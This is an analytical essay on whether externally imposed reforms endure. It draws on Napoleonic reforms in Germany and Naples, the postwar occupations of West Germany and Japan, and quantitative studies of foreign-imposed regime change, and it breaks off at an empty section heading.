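In 1812 Prussia's prime minister, Karl August von Hardenberg, issued an edict to put the lowest level of rural administration under government officials. According to Lecce and Ogliari, the nobles reacted furiously and prevented it from taking effect. In 1816, a year after Napoleon's final defeat, a new measure strengthened the nobles' control of the countryside. Former serfs remained subject to forced labor and their landlords' courts until about 1850. The guild reform lasted, however, and Kopsidis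 and Bromley think that Prussia gave people more freedom to start a business than any French-ruled part of Germany did.

Prussia's reforms make a simple comparison of French-ruled territories with the rest misleading. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore built an index of reform, which averages the number of years that four reforms had been in force in each territory. By 1850 the civil code had been in force in the Duchy of Brunswick for 6 years, agrarian reform for 25, the abolition of serfdom for 26 and the abolition of guilds for 7, which gives a score of 16. The Rhineland scored 50.25. Baden, which the French never ruled but which adopted a version of their code in 1810, scored 34.25.

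The study then predicted each territory's score from the length of French rule and related the predicted score to urbanization. This leaves out reforms that rulers chose for themselves. Each extra point on the index was associated with 0.29 points more urbanization, so the gap between Brunswick and the Rhineland would correspond to about 10 points of urbanization. The method works only if French rule affected towns solely through these reforms.

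### Disputed dates and coal

Kopsidis and Bromley argue that the index is wrong. They dropped the abolition of serfdom from it, because serfdom had practically disappeared from most of western Germany before the French came, and changed 31 of the 57 dates for the other three reforms. In the Prussian province of Westphalia, for example, the original index counts the civil code from 1810 to 1815 and then not again until 1900. Kopsidis and Bromley count it from 1810 onward, because Prussia's own laws had much the same economic effect. With their dates, the average score in 1850 is 32.8 for the French-ruled territories, 28.5 for the others west of the Elbe and 32.0 for those east of it. If they are right, the French-ruled territories had hardly any head start.

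Their dates probably put equality before the law in Prussia too early. Edwards, who accepts their main criticisms, reports that in 1815 landlords in most Prussian territories outside the Rhineland regained the right to judge their former serfs' civil disputes, and that they kept it for decades. Those peasants therefore lacked the equality before the law promised in the edict of 1807.

Kopsidis and Bromley also think French rule was too short to change how people behaved. They calculate that only 5 percent of Germans lived under it for more than six years, but the figures in their population table give about 14 percent. They seem to have multiplied by the French-ruled share of the population twice. Their argument is still strong for Hanover, which had three years of French rule, and for the five territories that had six.

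They instead attribute German industrialization to coal. Mining expanded quickly from the 1840s, when railroads and then steelworks needed fuel. Three of the 19 territories had become major coal producers by 1900, and the French had ruled two of them, the Rhineland and Mark, in the Ruhr district. When Acemoglu and colleagues left out Mark, the estimate for 1900 fell only from 0.634 to 0.552. This does not rule out coal as the explanation, because the Rhineland also had coal and stayed in the comparison.

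Kopsidis and Bromley's alternative statistical model also has a weakness. It explains urbanization partly by the share of people working in agriculture, which is close to measuring the same thing twice. Still, coal explains why growth came after 1850 at least as well as a law code from the early 1800s does.

### Culture or geography?

Lecce and Ogliari suspected that French institutions worked better where people found them familiar. They studied 447 counties within Prussia's later borders, which included the Rhineland and Hanover. Because France was mostly Catholic, they used the share of Protestants in each county to measure its cultural distance from France. They measured prosperity mainly by the pay of male elementary school teachers in 1886.

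Among French-ruled counties, teachers' pay was about 8 percent lower where the Protestant share was 38 percentage points higher. The benefit of French rule disappeared once a county was around 70 percent Protestant, and almost half of the French-ruled counties were above that level. Lecce and Ogliari suggest that Catholic bishops and priests helped win people over, and that the French were more tactful in Catholic areas. In the Rhineland, the French held revolutionary festivals on the dates of popular religious holidays. Of 450 marriage certificates issued in Koblenz between 1798 and 1802, one in seven was for a marriage between a French person and a Rhinelander.

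Edwards has a simpler explanation. The Catholic counties under French rule were mostly in the far west, the Protestant ones were farther east, and the west was already richer. Around 1800, 14 of the 16 industrial regions in what became Prussia were in the Rhineland and Westphalia. Lecce and Ogliari left longitude out of their calculations because it was closely related to French rule. Without longitude, Edwards estimates that French rule raised teachers' pay by 12.7 percent in a county with no Protestants. With longitude included, the estimate is a 4 percent decrease, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

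He then also allowed for regional differences and used five measures of prosperity, with separate estimates for wholly Catholic and wholly Protestant counties. Eight of the ten estimates were negative, and the two positive ones were imprecise. Counties with 19 years of French rule did no better than those with three or six.

Acemoglu and colleagues had also considered longitude, and their estimate for 1900 rose to 0.893 when they let territories farther east grow at a different pace. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Acemoglu and colleagues followed towns over two centuries, whereas Edwards compared counties at the end of the period. But 13 territories are too few to separate the effects of French rule and location with any confidence, and Edwards's larger sample is better suited to doing so.

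Edwards's finding does not show that abolishing guilds and serfdom did nothing for growth. Many of the counties he used for comparison belonged to Prussia, which was carrying out its own reforms, so he was partly comparing reforms imposed by conquest with reforms made under threat. Nearly every county in the Rhineland came under French rule, so there are almost no neighboring counties from which to estimate how the region would have developed otherwise.

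### Schools and district capitals in Italy

Postigliola and Rota (2021), in *Institutions and literacy rates*, trace the gap in literacy between northern and southern Italy in 1861 to French educational reforms between 1801 and 1814. They estimate that the south's literacy rate would have been up to 70 percent higher if it had experienced Napoleonic rule as the north did. Postigliola and Rota (2025), in *Pathbreaking Institutions*, argue that the provinces with more French influence also developed stronger bureaucracies.

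The 2021 study uses each province's distance from Paris, which influenced how long the French stayed, to separate the effect of French rule from other causes. This approach has much the same problem as using longitude in Prussia, because provinces closer to Paris were also farther north and may have had other advantages that helped their people learn to read.

*Napoleonic Administrative Reforms and Development in the Italian Mezzogiorno*, by Cainelli, Ciccarelli and Ganau, avoids this problem by comparing towns within the Kingdom of Naples, which covered the southern mainland. French troops entered Naples in February 1806, and that August the new government abolished feudalism and divided the kingdom into 40 districts. It had to choose the district capitals quickly, and it mostly picked towns near the middle of each district. The paper compares 15 of these capitals with 959 towns that never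 had such a role. The two groups had grown at similar rates before 1806, but afterward the capitals gained about 2,000 more inhabitants on average than the other towns. The typical town in the sample had about 2,100 inhabitants.

The capitals also had more industry. In the 1850s they were 24 percentage points more likely to be manufacturing centers, and in 1911 they had about 30 more employees per 1,000 inhabitants. They were more likely to have a hospital, a secondary school and, later, a railroad station. They did not seem to grow by drawing people from neighboring towns.

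Cainelli and colleagues provide the most convincing evidence that a Napoleonic reform had lasting effects, but on a narrow question. They measured the benefit of being a capital, not of abolishing feudalism, which happened everywhere in the kingdom at once. The 15 towns also all kept their status until 1911. If declining towns tended to lose it, leaving those declining towns out makes the benefit look larger than it was.

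### What survived 1815

The French administrative system in Naples outlived French rule because the Bourbon kings, who returned in 1815, chose to keep it. In Germany, whether the reforms lasted depended largely on who took over. Acemoglu and colleagues use these dates, and where a reform lapsed, the second date is when it returned.

| Territory | Ruler after 1815 | Civil code | Agrarian reform | Guilds abolished |
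|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhineland | Prussia | 1802 | 1804 | 1795 |
| Province of Saxony | Prussia | 1808–15, 1900 | 1809 | 1809 |
| Brunswick | Old dynasty | 1808–14, 1900 | 1809–18, 1834 | 1808–15, 1864 |
| Hesse-Kassel | Old dynasty | 1808–14, 1900 | 1809–14, 1832 | 1808–16, 1869 |
| Hanover | Old dynasty | 1808–13, 1900 | 1809–14, 1833 | 1808–15, 1869 |
| Kingdom of Saxony (never French-ruled) | Unchanged | 1865 | 1832 | 1862 |
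| Württemberg (never French-ruled) | Unchanged | 1900 | 1836 | 1862 |

Kopsidis and Bromley put several of the later dates for the guilds and the civil code decades earlier, but they agree with all the later dates for agrarian reform.

Brunswick, Hesse-Kassel and the province of Saxony each had six years of French rule, so the length of the occupation cannot explain why only the province of Saxony kept its agrarian reform and stayed free of guilds. The more likely reason is that Prussia had already ended guild powers at home and did not want to revive them in its new provinces, whereas the returning dynasties relied on the old institutions to support their claim to rule. The Bourbons' choice in Naples is consistent with this, because a network of districts run by royal appointees strengthened the king, while equality before the law threatened the nobles whose support he needed.

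The length of French rule may have mattered more for the civil code. The French ruled the Rhineland for 19 years, long enough for their reforms to create a new elite with an interest in keeping them. This elite successfully defended the civil and commercial codes after Prussia took over. In the province of Saxony, where French rule lasted only six years, the civil code lapsed.

In *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (2009), an earlier version of the study, Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues wrote that the French reforms most likely worked because they were so radical and left local elites too weak to restore the old order. In the 2011 version, they call this only a possibility and acknowledge that they have no evidence for it. The idea is hard to reconcile with Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel, where rulers restored much of the old order within a few years.

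Those three territories carried out lasting agrarian reform between 1832 and 1834. The Kingdom of Saxony and Württemberg, which the French never ruled, did so in 1832 and 1836. A few years of imposed reform therefore made no visible difference to when lords finally lost their rights over the land. In the Rhineland, the French agrarian reforms lasted but changed relatively little, because most peasants already had nearly full property rights in their farms.

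## Why did the reforms imposed on West Germany and Japan last?

The United States and its allies occupied West Germany and Japan after the Second World War. They restored Japan's independence in 1952 and most of West Germany's in 1955, and both countries have stayed democratic. Neither had a restoration like those in Hanover and Brunswick after Napoleon's defeat. People who think outsiders can reform a society often start with these two cases, which are far from typical of foreign-imposed regime change.

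The occupiers ordered many reforms, and some hardly outlasted the occupation, even though American troops stayed in both countries. If the troops were the reason the other reforms lasted, the unpopular ones should have lasted too.

### Denazification

At the Yalta Conference in February 1945, the Allies resolved to "wipe out the Nazi party, Nazi laws, organisations and institutions" (quoted in *Problems of Political Reeducation in West Germany, 1945-1960*). In its zone of Germany, the American army began with a questionnaire of 131 questions about careers and politics, which people in important positions had to complete from July 1945. The army dismissed anyone who had been more than a nominal Nazi, even if nobody could replace him. By March 1946 it had almost 1.4 million completed questionnaires, according to German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of sources.

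American officers had too many people to judge, so a law of 5 March 1946 gave the job to German tribunals, which sorted people into major offenders, offenders, lesser offenders, followers and persons exonerated. Tribunal members included former resistance fighters, trade unionists, and professional and lay judges, according to the AlliiertenMuseum in Berlin. About 13.4 million adults had to fill in a registration form. *Analysis of Denazification Categories in the Western Occupation Zones (1949–1950)*, from German History in Documents and Images, reports that the law applied to 3,623,112 people and that the tribunals handled 950,126 cases, or about one in four. Amnesties, mainly for the young and the poor, covered most of the others.

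The tribunals classed about half the people they dealt with as followers, who usually paid a fine, and put fewer than 3 percent in the two worst categories. Defendants collected testimonials from neighbors and priests, which Germans called *Persilscheine* after a brand of washing powder. The tribunals tended to take the simple cases first. By the time they reached the serious ones, in 1948, the Americans wanted to finish the program, so an important Nazi could get off more lightly than a minor party member had two years earlier.

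West Germany's new parliament then let many of the dismissed officials return. A law it passed almost unanimously in 1951 gave most public servants who had lost their posts in 1945 a right to a job or a pension, and made public employers reserve a fifth of their positions for them. Many were refugees from the lost eastern territories whose offices no longer existed, but the law also covered officials the Allies had dismissed as Nazis, except the worst offenders.

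The purge may still have mattered, because it kept these officials out while other people founded the parties and newspapers and wrote the constitution. Dalton notes in *Changing Political Cultures* that the Western Allies gave newspaper licenses only to people with strong democratic views. An official who came back in 1951 had to work under rules he had not written, and his salary and pension now depended on following them.

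### The Basic Law

In July 1948 the American, British and French military governors told the leaders of the German states that they would accept only a constitution that was democratic and federal and guaranteed individual rights. Within those limits, 65 delegates chosen by the state parliaments wrote the text themselves. In early 1949 the governors objected that the draft gave the central government too much control over taxes, and they approved a compromise in May.

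The delegates who drafted the Basic Law were mostly trying to avoid repeating the failure of the Weimar Republic, the democracy that Hitler destroyed in 1933. For example, the Basic Law lets parliament remove a chancellor only by electing a successor. In the Weimar Republic, Communists and Nazis could bring down a government together even though they could never have governed together.

The constitution did not end Allied control. Merritt (1980), in *Political perspectives in Germany*, calls the years from 1949 to 1955 a period of "semisovereignty", in which Allied High Commissions kept rights over foreign policy and defense. In January 1953 the British used their remaining powers to arrest a circle of former Nazi officials who were trying to take over part of a governing party. By then West German institutions were also acting against former Nazis in politics. In 1952 the Federal Constitutional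 Court had banned the Socialist Reich Party, which drew on former Nazis and had won 11 percent of the vote in the state of Lower Saxony the year before.

### When West German opinion changed

The American military government repeatedly asked Germans in its zone whether National Socialism had been a bad idea or a good idea badly carried out. *OMGUS Survey of Trends in Attitudes toward National Socialism (1945–47)*, from German History in Documents and Images, gives the results.

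| Survey | Good idea badly carried out | Bad idea |
|---|---|---|
| November 1945 | 53 percent | 41 percent |
| July 1946 | 42 percent | 48 percent |
| August 1947 | 55 percent | 35 percent |

Some of this movement could be chance. The first survey in the wider series reached only 365 people, so a result near 50 percent has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 365), or about 5 points either way. The yearly averages are more reliable. According to German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey of Trends in German Public Opinion (1945–48)*, "good idea" averaged 52 percent in 1947, five points more than in 1946 and two more than in 1945. Two years of occupation had not turned Germans against Nazism. People under 30, who had grown up under Hitler, were the most attached to it, and 68 percent of them chose "good idea" in August 1947.

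History Today's *Good Times, Bad Times* reports that in 1951 almost half of West Germans still named 1933 to 1939 as the period when things had gone best for Germany. The question was vague, and most of the people who gave that answer probably did not want Hitler's government back. Many of them associated those years with jobs and order. Dalton puts the share of unrepentant Nazis just after the war at roughly one-sixth.

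The larger changes came in the 1950s and early 1960s. In December 1952, pollsters from the Allensbach institute found that 37 percent of West Germans thought it was better for Germany to have no Jews in the country, while 20 percent disagreed. By May 1963 the figures were 18 and 40 percent, according to Landschaftsverband Rheinland's *Coming to Terms with the Past*. Dalton finds that only a bare majority preferred a democratic system in the early 1950s, but nearly everyone did by the mid-1960s. The share who believed that members of parliament represented the public interest doubled between 1951 and 1964.

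There were setbacks. The Press' *Nationalism Increases* (January 1953) described a survey that found nationalism had been rising since mid-1951. Of those surveyed, 59 percent said Germans need not feel responsible for Nazi wrongs to the Jews, and only 26 percent approved of the reparations agreement with Israel.

Some people may also have become more careful about what they told pollsters. Allensbach asked whether Hitler would have been one of the greatest statesmen of the age if it had not been for the war. Between 1959 and 1961 the share who said yes fell from 41 to 30 percent, but the share who said no rose only from 42 to 43 percent. The rest of the change went to "don't know". Either these people had begun to doubt, or they had learned that it was no longer respectable to admire Hitler. If they had only learned to hide their admiration, the reform had at least changed what people could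 say in public.

West Germany therefore worked as a democracy for about ten years before most of its people were firmly committed to democracy. Something other than the occupiers' success in changing people's minds must have held the system together in the 1950s.

### The Japanese constitution

In Japan the American commander, General Douglas MacArthur, governed through the existing Japanese government. Early in 1946 a cabinet committee drafted a new constitution that left the emperor's authority almost intact. MacArthur told his own staff to write a different one, and about two dozen Americans did so in roughly a week. On 13 February they handed it to ministers who had expected to discuss the Japanese draft, and said MacArthur would put the text directly to the public if the cabinet refused it.

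The American staff's draft constitution made the emperor a symbol and gave sovereignty to the people. In Article 9, Japan renounced war and armed forces. This was plainly coercion, but the Japanese also contributed. The American staff had studied a draft by a private group of Japanese scholars that also placed sovereignty with the people. The Japanese parliament, the Diet, debated the text all summer and added a right to a minimum standard of living. The lower house passed it by 421 votes to 8.

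Japanese women had won the vote before the Americans started drafting the constitution. Ichikawa Fusae and other suffragists had campaigned for it since the 1920s. In 1930 and 1931 the lower house passed bills that would have let women vote in local elections, but none passed the House of Peers. Ichikawa began lobbying ministers again within weeks of the surrender. The cabinet agreed to women's suffrage in October 1945, just before MacArthur told the prime minister to introduce it, and 39 women won seats in the election of April 1946. Japanese women would probably have gained the vote within a few years under any elected government, as French and Italian women did at about this time. The occupation did more for equality within marriage. Beate Sirota, a 22-year-old on MacArthur's staff who had grown up in Tokyo, wrote this equality into the constitution, which overturned a civil code that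 had put wives under their husbands' authority.

### Land reform

Before the land reform, tenants farmed about 46 percent of Japan's farmland, and many paid around half of their rice crop in rent. Officials in the agriculture ministry had wanted to help tenants buy land since the 1920s, but landlords had too much influence in the Diet. The ministry got a modest bill through in December 1945. The occupation authorities rejected it as too weak, and a stronger law followed in October 1946.

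Under that law, the government bought all the land of absentee landlords. Landlords who lived in the village could keep about one hectare of rented land in most of the country, and the government bought the rest. It then sold the land to the tenants farming it. In each village, a committee of five tenants, three landlords and two owner-farmers decided which plots to transfer.

The law fixed the price of the land in yen, and prices in Japan rose more than tenfold between 1946 and 1949. A sum set in 1946 was therefore worth less than a tenth as much three years later. This made the reform close to confiscation for landlords and very cheap for tenants.

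By 1950 tenants farmed only about 10 percent of the land. The share of farm households that owned all or nearly all of their land had risen from under a third to more than three-fifths. The occupation ended in April 1952, and in July the Diet passed its own law keeping the limits on landlords. Few politicians wanted to fight an election against the new owners, who were now the largest group of voters in the countryside. Japan's land reform had the support of millions of ordinary families, whereas the French reforms in the Rhineland had been defended by a new elite.

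### The reverse course

From 1947 the United States cared less about reforming Japan and more about having a stable ally against communism, a shift historians call the reverse course. MacArthur banned a general strike in February 1947, and the following year he had the Japanese government end public employees' right to strike. Officials listed 325 companies as too powerful and considered breaking them up, but ordered only 11 to split. By 1950 employers were dismissing thousands of suspected communists, while the occupation let wartime leaders return to public life. Kishi Nobusuke, a wartime minister who had spent three years in prison as a suspected war criminal, became prime minister in 1957.

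The Americans also changed their minds about disarmament. When the Korean War began in 1950, MacArthur ordered Japan to form a "police reserve" of 75,000 men, which became the Self-Defense Forces in 1954. Richard Nixon, then vice president, said in Tokyo in 1953 that disarming Japan had been a mistake. Japan could have amended Article 9 with American approval at any time after 1952 but did not, so American enforcement cannot explain why the article survived. American protection probably helped, because it let Japanese voters keep a pacifist constitution without facing the Soviet Union or China alone.

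As of late 2026, Japan has never amended the constitution. A first amendment is more likely than it has been for years. Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) won two-thirds of the lower house by itself in February 2026 (Sakaiya 2026, *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era*). But an amendment also needs two-thirds of the upper house, where the ruling coalition lacks even a simple majority, and then approval in a referendum.

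The coalition partners disagree about what to change. According to Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026), the LDP would keep the wording of Article 9 and add an article that mentions the Self-Defense Forces. The Japan Innovation Party would delete the ban on "war potential" and establish a national defense force. Talks on a separate emergency clause have so far produced a draft outline. Takaichi wants a proposal in sight by her party's convention in February 2027.

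Sakaiya points out that voters broadly support the current military buildup but do not share the ruling party's view that Article 9 has to change. On 3 November, the constitution's eightieth anniversary, about 14,000 people rallied outside the Diet to defend it, according to Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP push to accelerate constitutional revision debate draws opposition* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state agency, and China has its own reasons to publicize such protests. Still, many Japanese are defending an American-drafted constitution against revision by their own government.

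### Was total defeat the reason?

The German army was still on foreign soil at the 1918 armistice, so nationalists could claim that traitors at home had lost the war. Such a claim was harder to believe after 1945, when foreign armies held the whole country. Even so, in November 1952, 36 percent of West Germans told the Allensbach polling institute that Germany would or might have won the war if there had been no resistance to Hitler, while 45 percent thought it would have lost anyway. But the people who might have used the old legend had no army, no party and, for several years, no newspapers.

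Defeated Germans also resented their occupiers less than one might expect. In surveys up to December 1946, only about 35 percent of Germans in the American zone considered the occupation a humiliation, according to German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey of Trends in German Public Opinion (1945–47)*.

The war and its aftermath changed German society in ways unrelated to the occupiers' plans for democracy. Ritter (1999) stresses that bombing and the arrival of millions of refugees mixed Protestants and Catholics who had lived apart. Binder's *A New Nation* describes how the Protestant town of Giessen was one-fifth Catholic by the mid-1950s. The mixing made it easier for one Christian party to replace the separate Catholic party of the Weimar years. Spicka considers such broad parties a crucial difference between Weimar and West Germany. Japan became a stable democracy without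 comparable mixing, so the mixing can be only part of the explanation for Germany.

### Experience, industry and officials

Both countries had held contested elections before their dictatorships. Germany had the Weimar Republic, and Japan had party governments for most of the 1920s and gave all adult men the vote in 1925. This gave the occupiers people to work with. Konrad Adenauer, the first West German chancellor, had been mayor of Cologne until the Nazis removed him. Giles describes how former members of the Catholic Center Party brought their shared past into postwar politics. But both earlier democracies had failed. In early 1946, German community leaders were almost evenly divided over whether democracy was possible in their country.

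Both countries also had modern industry and capable officials, which help to explain why the reforms took effect so quickly and thoroughly. Japan could not have transferred about a third of its farmland in a few years without a competent agriculture ministry and good land records. But the same factories and ministries had served the dictatorships just as well, so they do not explain why people kept the reforms.

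South Korea shows how much these conditions may have mattered. American forces occupied it in 1945 and have been there almost continuously since. It faced a more immediate communist threat than Japan did, and it also carried out a land reform. But it was poor, and Japan had ruled it as a colony with no parliament of its own. Authoritarian governments held power for most of the next four decades, until 1987, so American troops and a communist enemy were evidently not enough to secure a democracy.

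### Growth and the Soviet threat

Economic growth fits the timing of the change in West German opinion better than anything the occupiers did in the 1940s. Merritt writes that the economy was still in ruins in 1949 but had reached full employment by 1955. For the first time, Germans could associate democracy with a good living. Growth may also have let them avoid the subject of Nazism, as other scholars cited in Spicka's *Selling the Economic Miracle* argue. Voters moved toward the center in the same years. The three main parties' share of the vote rose from 72.1 percent in 1949 to 83.5 percent in 1953, according to Spicka's *Creating a CDU/CSU Public Relations Machine*.

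By the time of the recession of 1966–67, West Germans supported democracy for more than its economic results. A new far-right party won seats in several state parliaments, but in the national election of 1969 it got 4.3 percent of the vote and no seats. A recession as bad as that of the early 1930s might have endangered the system in 1952.

Fear of the Soviet Union gave West Germans a strong reason to accept the Western allies' terms. Merritt found that many would have preferred neutrality but believed that refusing to side with the West would only delay their independence. The same fear also weakened reform in some ways, since it was a reason to bring back experienced officials in Germany and to stop breaking up companies in Japan. Anticommunism did not necessarily lead to democracy. When American pollsters made Germans choose between Nazism and communism in 1947, more chose Nazism.

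### East Germany

East Germans had voted in the same Weimar elections as West Germans, lived under the same Nazi government and suffered the same defeat. Saxony, in the East, was one of the most industrial regions in Europe. The main difference after 1945 was the occupier. The Soviet Union forced the Social Democrats in its zone to merge with the Communists in 1946, and the resulting party ruled without free elections for forty years. So no condition that the two halves shared can explain by itself why the West became a democracy.

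The Soviet system in East Germany lasted only while Soviet troops protected it. When strikes turned into an uprising in June 1953, Soviet tanks suppressed it. In the fall of 1989, Soviet troops stayed in their barracks during the mass protests, and the Communists lost power within months. *Communists and Democrats*, which uses a survey from early 1990, found that East Germans voiced support for democratic attitudes. Dalton writes that most analysts had thought the regime had taught its citizens to accept communism.

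East Germans had come to support democracy without a Western occupation or any democratic institutions, though about three-quarters of them regularly watched West German television. This suggests that Germans did not need Western soldiers to make them want democracy, although East Germans could not have it until Soviet troops stood aside. The survey that found this support may exaggerate its depth, because people answered it at a moment of great enthusiasm.

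Other differences between East and West Germany complicate the comparison. The Soviet Union took far heavier reparations from its zone, which made the East poorer. About 3 million people also left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and they were probably more hostile to the regime than those who stayed. Their departure should have made communism easier to keep, which makes its quick collapse in 1989 more striking.

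### Reforms people wanted and reforms they put up with

The reforms that had only weak support inside West Germany and Japan can be set beside the ones with many defenders.

| Reform | Support inside the country | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for women (Japan) | Suffragists, then half the electorate | Kept |
| Land reform (Japan) | Millions of former tenants | Kept under a Japanese law of 1952 |
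| Article 9 (Japan) | The left and much of the public | Text kept, though Japan has armed forces |
| Town and village police (Japan) | Weak, partly because of the cost | Replaced by prefectural forces in 1954 |
| Elected school boards (Japan) | Mainly the teachers' union | Replaced by appointed boards in 1956 |
| Basic Law (West Germany) | Nearly all the main parties | Kept, and amended more than 60 times |
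| Purge of officials (West Germany) | Weak | Largely undone in 1951 |
| Common secondary schools (West Germany) | Mainly some Social Democrats | Most states kept separate types of school |

American troops were in the country each time one of these reforms failed, but the United States did not use them to save it. Japan's teachers fought hard for the elected school boards and lost. A reform needed enough committed supporters to make repeal politically risky for an elected government.

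It is harder to say why democracy itself lasted, because West Germans and the Allies both had reasons to keep it. The foreign guarantee was probably most important in the early 1950s, when only a bare majority of West Germans preferred a democratic system and the Allies could still step in. Without that guarantee, a nationalist government might have come to power and weakened the new constitution, although a return to Nazism was unlikely. After the mid-1960s, the Allies had little left to enforce. When they gave up their last rights over Germany in 1990, and the Soviet threat disappeared soon afterward, no significant party in the west of the country proposed abandoning democracy.

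## How often does foreign-imposed regime change succeed?

Most countries whose governments were removed by foreign armies did not become lasting democracies, though West Germany and Japan did. *Forced to Be Free* (Monten and Downes, 2013) counts a case as foreign-imposed regime change when a foreign government removes a country's effective leader by force or threats and the country remains formally independent. This definition covers both invasions and coups arranged by foreign intelligence services.

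Success can mean that the target government fell, that democracy followed, or that peace followed. The table shows how five American attempts fared on each measure, based on accounts in DW's *The checkered history of US regime change operations* (2026), Field's *Trump wants regime change in Iran* (2026), and Downes and O'Rourke's *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela*.

| Attempt | Government fell | Democracy followed | Peace followed |
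|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala, 1954 (coup) | Yes | No, military rule | No, a 36-year civil war |
| Cuba, 1961 (landing by exiles) | No | No | No, the missile crisis came the next year |
| Panama, 1989 (invasion) | Yes | Yes, the winner of that year's election took office | Yes |
| Iraq, 2003 (invasion) | Yes | Very little in the first decade | No, insurgency and sectarian war |
| Libya, 2011 (airstrikes in support of rebels) | Yes | No | No, years of civil war |

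### Bringing the government down

The main datasets mostly list leaders who fell, so they cannot show how often attempts at regime change bring down a government. The best exception is Lindsey O'Rourke's study of American covert operations during the Cold War, which also counts failures. She found 64 attempts, and DW gives their success rate as about 40 percent. *Persistent Failure* (Malis, Querubin and Satyanath 2020) describes an earlier list of 25 successes and 32 failures, a success rate of 44 percent.

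Success depended heavily on the method. Support for armed dissidents toppled the government in only about 10 percent of cases, while coups worked more often. Plots to assassinate foreign leaders repeatedly failed. Threats of invasion have worked only against very weak states, such as the three Baltic countries that Stalin threatened in 1940. Downes and O'Rourke wrote in late 2025 that the United States had never ousted a foreign leader through airpower alone.

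The true success rate of covert operations may be below 40 percent. Malis and colleagues point out that records of secret operations are more likely to surface when the operation succeeds or fails spectacularly, so plots that failed quietly could be missing from the list.

### Whether democracy follows

Monten and Downes analyzed 70 twentieth-century regime changes, using matching to compare each country with others that had similar domestic conditions but no regime change. If, hypothetically, a poor country's democracy score rose from 3 to 5 in the decade after an invasion, while the scores of similar poor countries that nobody invaded rose from 3 to 4.8, the invasion would account for at most 0.2 points of the increase.

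On average, foreign-imposed regime change produced only a small gain in democracy. The study's policy brief, the Belfer Center's *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, reports that target countries were no more likely than similar countries to become consolidated democracies. Democracies that intervened did no better than dictatorships, and the United States did no better than other democracies.

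Interveners had the least success in promoting democracy when they replaced a leader and left the political system alone. The Shah of Iran and Augusto Pinochet of Chile, who came to power in American-backed coups, had no interest in risking their positions in free elections. Building new institutions, for instance by sponsoring elections, worked better, but only in countries that were fairly wealthy and socially homogeneous, or that had had representative government before. West Germany and Japan had industrial economies and little ethnic division, whereas the invasion of Iraq set off a conflict between Sunni and Shia communities.

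Some of the apparent successes are restorations. In 1944 and 1945 the Allies returned elected governments to power in France, Belgium and the Netherlands. These countries had been democracies until Germany occupied them, so they provide little evidence that outsiders can create a democracy.

Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, accepts most of this but thinks the study may underrate active efforts to build democracy. Those efforts had a strong positive relationship with democracy in a model using all 6,618 observations. In the matched comparisons, the relationship was significant only at the 10 percent level, short of the usual 5 percent standard. Peceny agrees that the matched comparisons deserve more weight, since many of the other observations come from countries that were never comparable.

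Peceny's main objection is to the choice of cases. The data omit foreign interventions to settle civil wars, such as the one that led to the Dayton Accords in Bosnia, although several countries became consolidated democracies after United Nations missions. They also omit American pressure on friendly governments, as in El Salvador in the 1980s. Including these cases might make intervention look more successful. But the data also leave out failed attempts to remove a leader, such as American support for the UNITA rebels in Angola, and including those might make it look less successful. He suspects the additions would roughly cancel out.

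The cases that most favor intervention are not regime changes in the usual sense. In El Salvador, the United States pushed an allied government to hold more democratic elections without deposing its leader. If this worked, it shows that outsiders can help a country democratize, but it does not support overthrowing governments.

### Whether peace follows

*Catastrophic Success* (Downes 2023) extends the analysis to civil war, the fate of the new leaders and later conflict between the intervening and target countries. It covers about 120 regime changes from 1816 to 2011.

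Downes has published estimates ranging from a third to more than 40 percent for how often civil war followed foreign-imposed regime change within ten years. The higher figure, from a 2011 essay excerpted in Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn’t Work*, is a percentage of the states that experienced regime change. The lower figure is consistent with the method of Downes's book, which counts each regime change separately. The two can differ because some countries had more than one regime change. Suppose one country has three regime changes and three others have one each, and civil war follows one of the first country's three and one of the other three. Then two of six regime changes led to civil war, or 33 percent, but two of four countries had one, or 50 percent. A third is therefore the better estimate of the risk from a single regime change.

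Some of the violence was part of the takeover itself. After Romania unseated Hungary's Communist government in 1919, the new ruler's supporters killed about 5,000 people. In other cases, war began when the losers regrouped. Vietnam's army quickly defeated the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia in 1978 and 1979, but the group's leaders escaped to the jungle along the border and fought on for a decade.

Downes thinks regime change goes wrong in two main ways, one of which is that a defeated army can break up and send thousands of armed men into the countryside. According to Responsible Statecraft's *No way around it, all regime change policies are bound to crash* (2021), a review of his book, the Iraqi army had already disintegrated before the American administrator Paul Bremer formally disbanded it. Better decisions in Baghdad might have made the insurgency smaller, but the invasion had already created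 the conditions for it.

An imposed leader has to satisfy both a foreign patron and the population, who usually want different things. Obeying the patron makes a revolt more likely, but a leader who defies the patron can lose the support that keeps him in office. Downes and O'Rourke found that opponents later removed nearly half of all imposed leaders by force.

The Dish's *The Odds Of A Civil War* (2011) summarizes an early version of the research, which found that civil war became more likely when outsiders installed a new leader, but not when they restored one who had recently lost power. The risk was greatest in poor or ethnically divided countries and after defeat in a war between states.

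In a short review of the book, Ray criticizes its choice of control variables, the factors held constant in the statistics. He thinks Downes should not have controlled for anything that regime change itself affects. For example, if an invasion ruins the economy and the ruined economy leads to civil war, holding economic conditions constant hides part of the harm the invasion did, and the real effect would be larger than the estimate.

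The evidence on whether regime change brings peace between the intervener and the target is mixed. E-International Relations cites a study of wars between states since 1914, which found that peace lasted significantly longer when the victor imposed a new regime on the loser. But Downes and O'Rourke (2016), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, found that regime change damages relations more often than it improves them. The results may be compatible, because the study of wars compares regime change with other ways of ending a war, while Downes and O'Rourke also include coups and interventions against countries the intervener had not been fighting.

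### How the choice of targets affects the figures

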